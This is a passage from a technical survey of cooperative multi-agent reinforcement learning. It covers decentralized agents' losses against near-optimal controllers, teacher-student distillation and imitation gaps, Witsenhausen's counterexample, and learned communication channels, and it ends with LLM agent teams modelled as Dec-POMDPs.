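Experiments usually compare trained agents with one another, which does not show how far they all fall short of a near-optimal controller. Bhustali and colleagues measured this shortfall in systems small enough to compute such a controller. Each system has four components that gradually deteriorate. Each component has its own agent, which at each step can do nothing, inspect the component or repair it. Inspections sometimes give the wrong result. The agents share the costs of inspections, repairs and the risk of system failure, plus a fixed charge whenever any of them intervenes.

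The systems differ in how many components must work. A series system needs all four, while a parallel system needs only one. The table shows how far each method's cost exceeded the near-optimal controller's, using the best of ten training runs:

| Components needed | Better joint-action method | Separate actors that see everything | Best method with local observations | Mean of seven methods with separate actions |
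|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (series) | 0.3% | 0.3% | −0.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 1 (parallel) | 0.8% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 10.3% |

The gap of −0.1% is within the margin of error.

The results fit the two-component example. When every component is essential, an agent can decide when to repair without considering the others. With spare components, a repair may be wasted if another agent is already keeping the system running. Bhustali and colleagues found the same trend in systems with two or three components and under different costs. But they tuned the algorithms only on the system that needs three components, so some of the loss in the parallel system may come from poorly chosen settings.

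In six of the seven methods averaged, each agent received only an identifier and the estimated probabilities that its own component was in each of three damage states. It did not receive the time step or the estimates for the other components. In the seventh method, DCMAC, every actor received the estimates for all four components, but each chose its action separately.

DCMAC's 6.8% gap in the parallel system cannot come from missing information. It also cannot come from choosing actions separately, because a team with one shared reward does not need shared randomness. DCMAC's best run maintained only component 2, whereas the near-optimal controller maintained components 1 and 2. Four of the ten runs of one joint-action method got stuck in the same way, ending at about the same cost as DCMAC.

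The best method with local observations used separate actors and a centralized critic. Its agents learned to repair components 1 and 2 every five steps, at different times, and to leave the other two alone. They never inspected anything, so each agent's estimate of its component's condition changed predictably between repairs, and the agent could use it to track the time since the last repair.

The best separate policies cannot cost more than this policy, so missing information accounts for a loss of at most 6.3%, measured against the near-optimal controller. At least four percentage points of the 10.3% mean loss must be training loss. The remaining 6.3 points could come from missing information or from training, because Bhustali and colleagues did not compute the best separate policies. Some of it may also come from leaving out the time step, which a controller does not need in an endless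 task but separate agents might use to coordinate.

The true gaps could be larger, because the controller may not be optimal. After 48 hours of computation, its cost in the parallel system was 50.4, while the approximate lower bound on the optimal cost was 43.7. The trained agents still did much better than a conventional maintenance rule with optimized inspection intervals and repair thresholds, which cost 39% more than the controller.

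For larger teams, even a near-optimal controller is usually impractical to find. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for coordination failures without one by checking whether agents trained with Q-learning expect similar future rewards at the start of an episode. In a game where one agent must guide another to a landmark, they combined this check with a search for difficult starting positions. About 23% of the episodes they selected had unusually low rewards, compared with 5% of random episodes. The check helped little in a coin-collecting game where the starting position hardly affected the outcome. It also cannot distinguish training loss from information loss, since agents with different observations may reasonably expect different rewards.

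## Copying a centrally controlled team into separate agents

A central controller can avoid some of the poor policies in which separately trained agents get stuck. In the Climb Game, for example, the methods that chose joint actions directly always found the best pair. Teacher-student training tries to pass this advantage on to separate agents:

1. Train a teacher that receives every agent's observations and picks the joint action.
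2. Run the teacher, and record each agent's local history and the action the teacher chose for it.
3. Train a student for each agent to predict these actions from the agent's local history alone.
4. Deploy the students without the teacher.

The third step is ordinary supervised learning, which researchers call behavior cloning. Even with unlimited data, the students can do much worse than both the teacher and the best separate policies.

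### Averaging over what the student cannot see

Let s be the state that the teacher sees and o the student's observation. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a perfectly trained student learns

π_student(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

The student learns the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that look the same to the student. The term "imitation gap" originally referred to the resulting mismatch between the two policies, but later work and the rest of this section use it for the performance that the student loses.

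In two-step Dec-Tiger, the controller has the agents open a door only if both heard the tiger on the same side. Under the controller, an agent that heard the tiger on the left therefore opens the right-hand door in 74.5% of cases and listens again in the rest, and its student learns to do the same with those probabilities. Two such students earn −11.7 on average, whereas they would earn −4 by listening twice. Copying therefore causes a training loss of 7.7, on top of the information loss.

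Students also fail to learn how to look for information, because the teacher never needs to. In an example based on one by Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a row of 21 squares, and the goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks there in 10 steps. The student sees only the squares next to it. Its best policy is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But the teacher's instructions are "left" half the time and "right" half the time, so the student wanders at random until it is next to an end, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

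### Copying correlated choices separately

The other failure can occur even when every agent sees everything. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, consider three agents that must each output an integer so that the total is 10. Suppose the teacher picks 3 or 4 for agent 1 with equal probability, then always 3 for agent 2, and then whatever number agent 3 needs to complete the total, so it always succeeds.

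The students for agents 1 and 3 each learn to output 3 half the time and 4 half the time, but they draw separately:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1/4 |

The students succeed half the time, although separate agents that always output 4, 3 and 3 would never fail. The information loss is zero, and the whole loss comes from copying a policy that separate agents cannot carry out. A more random teacher makes the problem worse. If the teacher picked agent 1's number from k equally likely values, the students would succeed only 1/k of the time. Training methods that reward randomness to encourage exploration can therefore produce teachers that are harder to copy.

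When actions are continuous, students often learn by minimizing squared error, which leads them to output the teacher's average action. If a teacher steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, the average action is to drive straight into it.

### When a copy can be exact

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for a zero imitation gap with a single student. Once the student's observation is known, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher sees:

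a_teacher ⊥ o_teacher | o_student

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In a team, this independence must hold for every agent, and the teacher must also choose the agents' actions independently of one another. When both conditions hold, both terms in Vyaltsev and colleagues' measure from the first section are zero. A teacher that always plays 4, 3, 3 meets these conditions, but one that randomizes the first number does not.

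A student can sometimes earn as much reward as the teacher without matching its actions, as a fixed 4, 3, 3 does. So when the condition fails, exact copying is impossible, but the team doesn't necessarily lose reward.

### How small errors add up

A student that nearly matches its teacher can still do badly over a long task, because one mistake may lead to situations that the teacher never visited. Suppose the student departs from a deterministic teacher with probability ε at each of H steps, and each step is worth at most one point. A mistake can lose all the points that remain, so the expected loss is at most

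εH + ε(H − 1) + … + ε ≤ εH²

The loss also cannot exceed H. With a 1% error rate, the bound is 1 point out of 10 for a ten-step task, but all 100 points for a hundred-step task. In a team, one student's mistake can spoil the joint action, so ten students may each need an error rate of 0.1% to keep the team's rate at about 1%.

The usual remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The student acts, the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, and the student trains on the enlarged dataset. This often helps, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid the H² growth in the worst case, even if it can query the teacher.

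DAgger also leaves the missing information missing. Mammadov and colleagues tested it on single-agent tasks in which the teacher sees more than the student. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, while the student sees only those ahead. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. The table shows success rates:

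| Task | Teacher | Behavior cloning | DAgger | Student trained on reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 100% | 24% | 38% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 100% | 12% | 15% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 100% | 28% | 84% | 78% |

When the students received the teacher's observations instead, all the imitation methods matched or approached the teacher, so missing information explains most of the failures. In the first two tasks, students did better without a teacher.

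*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) finds that whether copying a teacher works better than learning directly from reward depends on how random the hidden dynamics are. It also finds that a teacher trained with extra noise in its movements can be better to copy than the teacher that performs best, perhaps because the noisy teacher leaves more room for error.

### Restricting what the teacher uses

Developers often let a student continue learning from reward after it has copied the teacher. Weihs and colleagues show how this can fail. An agent faces four doors. One is worth 1 and opens only with a long fixed code. Of the other three, one chosen at random is worth 2 and the other two are worth −2 each. A teacher that sees the values earns 2 every time without using the code. Its student can't see them, so it opens one of those three doors at random and earns −2/3 on average, when it could earn 1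 by learning the code. To improve, it must abandon what it copied and find the code by chance.

The ADVISOR method sets how much the student imitates the teacher in each situation. An auxiliary network predicts the teacher's action from the student's observation. The student mostly imitates where the prediction is good and mostly learns from reward where it is poor. When it learns from reward, it loses the teacher's help, so it may still fail to find a good policy.

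RAIL instead prevents the teacher from using information that the student lacks. Two encoders convert the teacher's and the student's observations into a common representation, and are trained to give matching outputs for the same state and different outputs for different states. The teacher learns its policy from this representation, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder. RAIL's students succeeded in 100% of Corners and TunnelVision episodes and 98% of CollectHealth episodes. A network used to predict the target corner from the teacher's representation was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as guessing.

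The method depends on keeping the teacher's reward training from adjusting the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed this adjustment, the representation took in the teacher's private information, and student success in Corners fell to 28%. The method has no formal guarantee, and its perfect score in Corners does not mean that the student performs as well as an informed teacher, because the student has to search but can visit all four corners in 28 of the 60 moves allowed. A team version would also need a way to stop the teacher from correlating the agents' random choices.

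### Converting a dependent policy into an independent one

Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) prove in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* that for any joint policy in which the agents' choices depend on one another, some product policy, in which each agent chooses independently, has the same value in every state. This is closely related to the earlier result that a team with one shared reward gains nothing by randomizing its actions.

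Multi-agent conditional policy factorization (MACPF) trains each agent's independent policy together with a correction that depends on the actions already chosen for earlier agents. The corrected policies gather the training data, so the team explores in a coordinated way. The independent policies learn action values from the same data, and developers discard the corrections before deployment.

Wang and colleagues tested MACPF on a game with two agents, four actions each and two optimal joint actions. Its independent policies found one of the optimal joint actions in all five runs. QPLEX did so in three runs, and QMIX and MAPPO in none. MACPF also matched or beat the best of four other methods on 16 of 18 StarCraft maps. Wang and colleagues compared MACPF's independent and corrected policies on four maps, and the two performed about equally well throughout training.

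The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state. That assumption fails in the treasure game, where separate policies cannot match a teacher that gives agent 2 access to agent 1's observation. The practical algorithm replaces the state with each agent's local history, so like any other method, it can lose reward because of missing information. The theorem also proves only that a good independent policy exists, not that training will find it. That policy may not keep the teacher's mixture of actions, which matters if an opponent could exploit a predictable team.

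### Mixing student behavior into training

Another approach is to adapt the teacher during training to the less informed agents that will replace it. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a teacher team whose members share their internal memories, alongside students that each see only their own histories. At first, the teacher gathers nearly all the training data, but the chance that the students act instead gradually rises, reaching 99% in the StarCraft tasks.

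They also change how the teacher estimates future reward. Half of its Q-learning calculations assume that the students will choose the next action, so the teacher assigns a lower value to plans that work only if every agent stays fully informed.

These changes mattered most in Hallway, where agents must reach a goal simultaneously without seeing one another. The students succeeded almost every time with well-chosen settings and scored between 60% and 90% with others. Wojtala and colleagues believe their method is the first to solve the task without messages at run time. On one difficult StarCraft map, however, the students still performed worse than the teacher. The method makes the teacher account for what the students cannot observe, but the students still lack that information and are not guaranteed to reach their best policies.

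### Keeping the teacher within reach

Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization (MAGPO), the method that Li and colleagues propose, limits how far the teacher can move ahead of its students. Its teacher, called the guider, picks actions one agent at a time, so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. The students, called learners, act independently. Training repeats four steps:

1. The guider acts and gathers data.
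2. The guider updates its policy to earn more reward.
3. The learners move as close as they can to the updated guider.
4. The guider resets to the learners' joint policy.

Because of the reset, the guider cannot build up a complicated strategy over many updates that the learners are unable to follow.

Li and colleagues prove that the learners never get worse. Let π be their current joint policy and Q(s, a) the expected future reward from joint action a in state s. With step size η, the guider's update gives

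μ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(ηQ(s, a))

The new learners π′ minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π′ ‖ μ). They could have stayed at π, so π′ must be at least as close to μ. Written out, this means that

η (E_π′[Q] − E_π[Q]) ≥ D(π′ ‖ π) ≥ 0

The new learners' actions are therefore at least as good on average in every state, and the team's value cannot fall.

The proof assumes exact updates and agents that all see the full state. Even then, the team can stop improving before it reaches the best policy. In the door game, two learners that each toss a fair coin keep doing so if η is below 2, and keep earning 1/2. In practice, small differences between their policies would usually break the tie, as in the XOR game.

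The direction of the divergence also matters. Behavior cloning penalizes students for leaving out anything the teacher does, so they keep all of its options. D(π′ ‖ μ) instead penalizes learners for doing things the guider avoids. If the guider randomized between 3 and 4 in the sum-to-ten task, learners that minimized this divergence exactly would have to settle on either 4, 3, 3 or 3, 3, 4 to avoid totals of 9 and 11. The practical algorithm loses this benefit because it trains each learner against the guider's recorded choices for earlier agents. Agent 3's target would be 3 half the time and 4 half the time, so training would not favor either.

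The practical version instead penalizes the guider when its probability for an action falls outside the range from 1/δ to δ times the learner's. In the sum-to-ten task, the guider gives agent 3's correct number a probability of 1 and the learner gives it 1/2, a ratio of 2, so a δ of 1.5 would discourage this strategy. The penalty keeps the guider close to the learners but does not reset it to their exact policy, so the proof does not cover the practical version.

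Li and colleagues tested MAGPO on 43 tasks in six environments. It beat every other method with separate execution on 32 tasks, and on 20 it beat all the other methods tested, including two with centralized execution. One environment, CoordSum, extends the sum-to-ten task. In each of 100 rounds, the agents see a random target and must choose numbers that add up to it. An opponent guesses that agent 1 will choose the number it has chosen most often for that target. A correct total earns 2 points, or 1 if the opponent guesses correctly.

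| Agents, choices per agent, highest target | Central teacher (Sable) | Direct copies | MAGPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10, 30 | 154 | 112 | 153 | 156 |
| 3, 30, 50 | 125 | 76 | 157 | 158 |
| 5, 20, 80 | 48 | 20 | 158 | 143 |
| 8, 15, 100 | 29 | 24 | 130 | 127 |

All agents in CoordSum see the same thing, so none of these differences come from missing information. In the two smaller tasks, the direct copies scored about 40 to 50 points less than Sable, the kind of teacher they learned from. In the larger tasks, Sable did badly too, so copying explains only part of the failure. MAPPO, which has no teacher, did about as well as MAGPO on three of the four tasks. Separate agents can avoid being predictable here without shared randomness, because they see the round number and can use it to vary agent 1's choice.

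In all 15 warehouse tasks, where robots do have different observations, MAGPO had a higher average score than MAPPO and the direct copies. In one task with four robots, the teacher scored 43.6, MAGPO 31.0, MAPPO 26.3 and the direct copies 14.4. Nobody has computed the best separate policies for this task, so the 12.6-point gap between the teacher and MAGPO could come from missing information, training, or both.

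The best value of δ also varied by task, so developers have to tune it for each one. A tight limit worked better in CoordSum with five agents, where the guider tended to learn strategies that the learners could not copy. A looser limit worked better in a warehouse task where copying was easier.

### Copying from recorded behavior

Some recent methods train the teacher on a fixed dataset of joint actions instead of letting it explore. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) uses a generative model that turns random noise into joint actions, then trains separate agents to reproduce its output. The paper also bounds the distance between the joint policy and the agents' separate policies.

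*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) finds that such teachers can introduce errors of their own. If nearby noise values lead to different coordinated actions during training, the teacher may learn to produce an action in between. The paper's method, MoSDOT, first divides the noise into regions, one for each coordinated action in the data, each sized to match how often its action occurs.

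This gave a teacher that almost always chose a correct pair of actions in a version of the XOR game, but its students still mixed actions from the two correct pairs because each student drew its own noise. When all the students received a common random signal, they chose actions from the same pair. Improving the teacher therefore cannot remove the loss caused by separate randomization, but a shared seed can, without revealing any observations. MoSDOT had the highest average reward on the original StarCraft tasks, 16.7 against 15.6 for the next best methods. On the newer StarCraft tasks it averaged 11.9, behind the best method's 14.0.

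Vyaltsev and colleagues use messages to remove the same loss. Their agents start with random intentions, exchange them with neighbours and revise them over several rounds before acting. In the corridor task, this produced valid joint actions 94.8% of the time after four rounds and 99.9% after twelve. The rate was only about 50% for three methods in which agents communicated but then drew their actions separately. Messages solve this problem only if they contain information about how each agent's random choice will turn out.

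Robots that can see one another may be able to coordinate without messages. Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-D*, trained two robot arms on demonstrations of lifting a basket around an obstacle, some passing on the left and some on the right. Each arm makes its own plan, carries out only the beginning, then plans again from what it observes, including the other arm's position. The arms succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. One arm's early movement can show which side it is taking in time for the other to follow. Agents that must act only once, at the same moment, cannot adjust this way.

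## Sending information through actions or a limited channel

Two robot arms that can see each other, as in the basket experiment, exchange information by moving. Any agent can do the same without a message channel if its actions change what a teammate later observes. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication.

### When an action can carry a message

Agent 1 can signal to agent 2 only if, for some history h₂ and some pair of actions a₁ and a₁′,

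P(o₂ | h₂, a₁) ≠ P(o₂ | h₂, a₁′)

where o₂ is a later observation of agent 2. For the signal to be useful, agent 1 must also know something that would change agent 2's choice, and agent 2 must still have a choice to make. Agent 2 must know agent 1's policy too, or it cannot interpret what it sees. Agents that train together can settle on a code during training. They still follow a product policy, since each draws its action from its own local history, but the histories now contain more.

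Agents cannot signal to each other when their transitions and observations are independent in Goldman and Zilberstein's sense, meaning that the state splits into one part per agent and each agent affects and observes only its own part. This was true of the two robots that tried to meet on a grid without seeing each other. If each robot also carried a flashlight that changed what the other could see, they could signal with the flashlights.

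Sending a signal often lowers the team's score. Suppose agent 1 in the treasure game has a lamp that agent 2 can see, and switching it on subtracts c points. The treasure is on the left 80% of the time. Without a signal, both agents do best to open the left door every time, and they score 0.8 on average. If agent 1 switches the lamp on only when the treasure is on the right, the team averages 1 − 0.2c, which is an improvement for any c below 1. If agent 1 switches it on only when the treasure is on the left, the team averages 1 − 0.8c, which is an improvement only for c below 1/4. A good code therefore uses the lamp for the rarer case and signals the more common one by leaving it off, which is just as informative and loses no points.

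### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In the lamp example, the signal has no other effect on the task. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample is harder because the same action has to do the work and carry the information. Two controllers act in turn on a single number, the state:

1. The state starts at x₀, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and moves the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁, at a cost of k²u₁².
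3. Controller 2 sees only y = x₁ + n, where n is normal noise with standard deviation 1.
4. Controller 2 subtracts u₂ from the state, and the team pays the square of what remains, (x₁ − u₂)².

The team wants to minimize the expected total

E[k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²]

The standard parameters are k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Moving the state by one unit adds 0.04 to the cost, while a final state one unit from zero adds 1. Controller 1 knows the state exactly, but its moves add to the cost, whereas controller 2 can move the state without adding to the cost but cannot observe it clearly. Zhu and Başar (2026) note in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the cost would be zero if controller 2 also knew x₀, because controller 1 could leave the state alone and controller 2 could cancel it exactly.

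A linear rule, in which a controller multiplies what it sees by a constant, is optimal for a single controller with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal noise. With two controllers, the best response to a linear rule is also linear. If controller 1's rule is linear, x₁ has a normal distribution and controller 2's best estimate of x₁ is a constant times y. If controller 2's rule is linear, controller 1's cost is quadratic in x₁, so its best response is linear. A pair of linear rules can therefore be person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither controller can improve the result alone.

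Suppose controller 1 removes a fraction a of the state, so that x₁ = (1 − a)x₀. With the standard parameters, the team's cost is

J(a) = a² + 25(1 − a)² / (25(1 − a)² + 1)

The cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615, if controller 1 does nothing, and 1 if it removes the whole state. The lowest cost with linear signalling is 0.96, which controller 1 can reach by removing about 4% or about 96% of the state. This is only 0.16% lower than the cost of doing nothing.

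Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves the state to 5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The two values are ten noise standard deviations apart, so controller 2 can almost always tell which value the state has and cancel it. This lowers the team's average cost to 0.404, even though some of controller 1's moves seem to work against the task when considered alone. If x₀ is 0.5, for example, controller 1 makes the state ten times larger, which adds 0.81 to the cost.

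These are called quantizing rules because they replace a continuous range of states with a few levels. The levels should be far enough apart for controller 2 to distinguish them but close enough that controller 1 rarely has to move the state far. For example, controller 1 could round the state to the nearest multiple of 7. The squared distance it moves averages 7²/12, which adds 0.163 to the cost. Controller 2 rounds y in the same way and makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 3.5 in either direction, which happens about once in 2,150 attempts. Each mistake usually adds 49, or 0.023 when averaged over all attempts, so the total cost is about 0.186.

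The best rules found by computer have a similar shape. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found a rule with four steps on each side of zero. The steps slope slightly, so x₁ still varies a little within each one.

| Controller 1's rule | Cost of moving the state | Cost of what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
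| Best linear rule | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels, ±5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two levels, about ±4 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Nearest multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| Four steps on each side (Kron and colleagues) | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

*A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reached a loss of 0.166897, very close to the record set in 2017. A team using the best linear rules has a loss of 0.96. Missing information accounts for at most 0.167 of that, and the other 0.793 or more comes from restricting the team to linear rules.

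Kron and colleagues improved the two controllers' rules in turn. Exact best responses would keep two linear rules linear, but they restricted x₁ to a fixed grid of values, so their rules were never perfectly linear. They started with k = 3, where controller 1 hardly moves the state, and lowered k gradually. The steps appeared when k fell to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove exactly when a linear rule is best. If σ is at most 1/2, it always is. For larger σ, it is best only if k is at least

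k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²)

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. For σ = 5 this gives k_c ≈ 1.98, almost ten times the standard value of k. Below the boundary, the optimal rule is so irregular that no finite set of pieces built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can describe it exactly. Every rule with finitely many steps is therefore only an approximation, though its cost may be extremely close to the optimum.

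Linear rules are optimal for a large class of similar teams. In these teams, each controller knows everything known to the controllers whose actions affect what it sees, so there is nothing to signal. Witsenhausen's problem does not meet this condition because u₁ affects y but controller 2 does not know x₀.

Zhu and Başar study longer chains, where a controller in the middle must interpret one signal and send another with the same action. With three controllers and linear rules for the first two, the lowest total cost they found is 0.90, from an arrangement in which the first two each do part of the work. This arrangement has the lowest cost of the linear ones they found only when the starting variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range, controller 1 should cancel almost everything, and above it the first two controllers should leave almost everything to the last.

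### Separate message channels

A message channel lets agents inform each other without distorting their other actions. In the model used by Spaan and colleagues, each agent chooses an ordinary action and a message at every step, and its teammates receive the message at the next step as part of their observations. An agent may send nothing, and it is penalized only when it sends a message. A table of error probabilities can represent a noisy channel. The messages have no predefined meanings, so what they mean depends on the policies the planner finds.

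How much a channel helps depends on its limits. Free, immediate messages would let the team match a central controller, but in five-step Dec-Tiger a one-step delay removed most of that benefit. Goldman and Zilberstein find that agents with a direct channel need to send only their own observations to reach the best result. A one-way channel does not help in the game where both agents must announce x XOR y, but it fully solves the original treasure game, because only agent 1 has information to send.

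Repeating a noisy message can help, but the benefit is not proportional to the number of messages. Suppose the treasure is equally likely to be behind either door and agent 1's report is wrong 15% of the time. One report raises the team's score from 0.50 to 0.85. A second adds nothing, because agent 2 can't tell which report is right when the two disagree. With three reports, agent 2 can follow the majority and be right 93.9% of the time. If each report lowers the score by c, one is worth sending when c is below 0.35, and three are better than one only when c is below about 0.045.

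### Deciding when a message is worth its cost

Sometimes an agent can get the same information without a message. In an example from Spaan and colleagues, two agents must meet at one of two places, one good and one bad, and either agent can find out which is which by visiting a priest. Suppose each visit reduces the total reward by p and a message reduces it by m. If both agents visit the priest, they lose 2p. If one visits and tells the other, they lose p + m, so the message is worth sending if m is less than p.

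For harder problems, a planner can use the model of Liu and colleagues, in which the aim is to maximize the expected total reward minus the cost of communication:

E[Σ_t (r_t − κ_t)]

Here r_t is the reward at step t and κ_t is the penalty for the messages sent then. In small problems, a planner can work backwards and compare all the options exactly.

Three-step Dec-Tiger can be solved by hand. The agents listen twice, and before the last step each may send the other both of its sounds for a penalty of m. Without messages, they earn 5.19. If both send messages, they can act on all four sounds, opening a door if more came from one side and listening again if they are split two and two. This earns 13.02 before message penalties, as much as free communication at every step.

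If only agent 1 sends what it heard, it does not know what agent 2 heard. When agent 1's two sounds match, both agents open the same door. When agent 1's sounds conflict, it listens again, and agent 2 opens a door alone if its own two sounds match. This plan earns 10.27, not counting the penalty for sending the message.

| Messages before the last step | Expected total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.19 |
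| Agent 1 to agent 2 | 10.27 − m |
| Both ways | 13.02 − 2m |

Of these plans, both agents should send if m is below about 2.7, only one should send if m is between about 2.7 and 5.1, and neither should send if m is higher. If the agents exchanged sounds after the first round instead, they would earn only 8.8 − 2m, because the second sounds would stay private.

The agents can also send fewer messages by giving silence a meaning. If sending nothing means "I heard the tiger on the left twice", each agent sends a message only 63% of the time and the other still learns everything it needs. This requires agents to decide whether to send a message based on their private observations, which the efficient algorithms of Liu and colleagues do not allow.

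### Learning what to say

In most recent systems, agents learn what to send by trial and error. In early differentiable channels such as DIAL and CommNet, both from 2016, a message during training is a list of numbers passed from one agent's network to another's. The training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each number would affect the receiver's results, and adjust the sender accordingly. CommNet averages the agents' internal states and passes the average to everyone. IC3Net later added a gate that lets each agent decide whether to send, and TarMAC let receivers weight some messages more than others.

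Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, compared such methods under the same bandwidth limit, β:

σ × k × d ≤ β

In this formula, σ is the fraction of the team that receives each message, k is the number of rounds of messages per step, and d is the number of values in a message. At β = 64, cars that could not see one another successfully crossed a medium-difficulty junction in 77% of episodes with CommNet, 81% with IC3Net, 71% with TarMAC, and 97% with SLIM, the paper's own method.

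As β, the number of floating-point numbers in a message, fell from 64 to 1, most of the older methods got much worse, while SLIM's results fell only slightly. In CommNet and IC3Net, an agent chooses its own action using the same vector it sends to others, so shrinking the message also shrinks the agent's capacity to process its own observations. SLIM uses separate parts of the network for sending messages and choosing actions. Some of the drop in performance at low bandwidth therefore came from the older methods' design rather than from lost information. The limit is also less strict than it looks, since a single floating-point number can take billions of values.

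Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, set a much tighter limit of two bits per decision, enough to name one of four options. One of two simulated robots sees which of four targets is correct, and the other must act on it. The experiments compare a learned code with an engineered one that simply names the target. In the first task, a drone guides a ground vehicle. In the second, two arms handle a shared object, but the uninformed arm cannot sense the object's position. In the third, two humanoids carry an object with fixed handles. The table shows average success rates over 25 training runs:

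| | Drone and vehicle | Two arms | Two humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited message | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Engineered two-bit code | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Learned two-bit code | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| No messages | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |

The humanoids did not need messages because each could feel through the handles where the other was going. This is the indirect communication that Goldman and Zilberstein describe. The drone's messages were essential, but the 0% success rate without them exaggerates their value. A scripted vehicle without messages succeeded 24% of the time, so the silent agents failed partly because they had learned a poor policy.

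The engineered code reached a success rate of 0.936 with two bits, so the size of the channel cannot explain why the learned code scored 0.374 lower. That gap measures the loss from training. RIAL, a different learning method that treats messages as ordinary actions, reached 0.691. When Chauhan and Bera started training with agents from the engineered runs, whose receiver had already learned to use messages, the learned code reached 0.857. Those agents had also learned to move and had trained for twice as long, so the comparison overstates the benefit of a trained receiver. It still shows that the channel can carry a successful learned code, and that the main difficulty is finding one from scratch.

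Agents can also learn when to send messages. The 2026 paper *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* uses a gate that sends a message only when its score exceeds 0.5. Removing the gate's estimate of how much coordination the situation requires reduced performance by 12.1%, more than removing any other input did.

### Losing the channel at run time

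Canesse and colleagues trained each system from scratch for every bandwidth limit, so their results do not show what happens when a working channel suddenly fails. A sudden failure can be worse than never having had a channel. In two-step Dec-Tiger, agents that exchange their first sounds earn 10.8. If the channel fails and each agent acts as though the other had heard the same thing, they earn −14.2. Agents that planned to work without a channel would earn −4. The total drop is 25, of which 14.8 comes from the missing information and 10.2 from continuing with a plan that depended on it. The agents could avoid the 10.2 loss if both knew the channel had failed and had agreed on a fallback.

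Other teams barely use their channel. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents on a small grid could send each other one bit per step. When the experimenters replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. The second agent did respond to messages, moving right 38% of the time after a 0 and 29% after a 1, but this made little difference to the result. Both agents could see the whole grid, so they had little to tell each other. Replacing the messages with 0 was also a mild test, because 0 was one of the two messages the agents already used.

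Agents can handle partial communication failures more easily if they experience them in training. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, consider a channel that may cut off the end of each message. Their agents build each message in order and learn to make the first part useful by itself. In a simulated inspection task, this made performance more reliable when bandwidth was lowest.

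Agents can also prepare for a complete loss of communication. Wojtala and colleagues trained student agents to act without messages by learning from a team that communicates. The students eventually matched that team on most of the hardest maps. On those maps, communication seems to have been more useful for finding a good policy than for carrying it out.

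## Language-model teams trained jointly and run separately

Agents built on large language models can send each other ordinary English, so they don't have to invent a language. But they still act separately when they work at the same time. Suppose one agent writes a helper function while another writes the main program that calls it. If the helper returns a list and the main program expects a single number, the combined program fails, even though each piece would work with code that matched it.

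### Prompts as observations, responses as actions

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models such a team as a Dec-POMDP. An agent's observation is its latest prompt, which may contain instructions, tool results or messages. Its action is a complete response, such as a paragraph, a function or a tool call. Each step is one turn of the conversation, and the horizon is the maximum number of turns. The agents share one reward, which often comes from an automatic check such as a set of software tests. The state also includes things the check cannot measure, such as what the user really wants, and these do not affect the reward.

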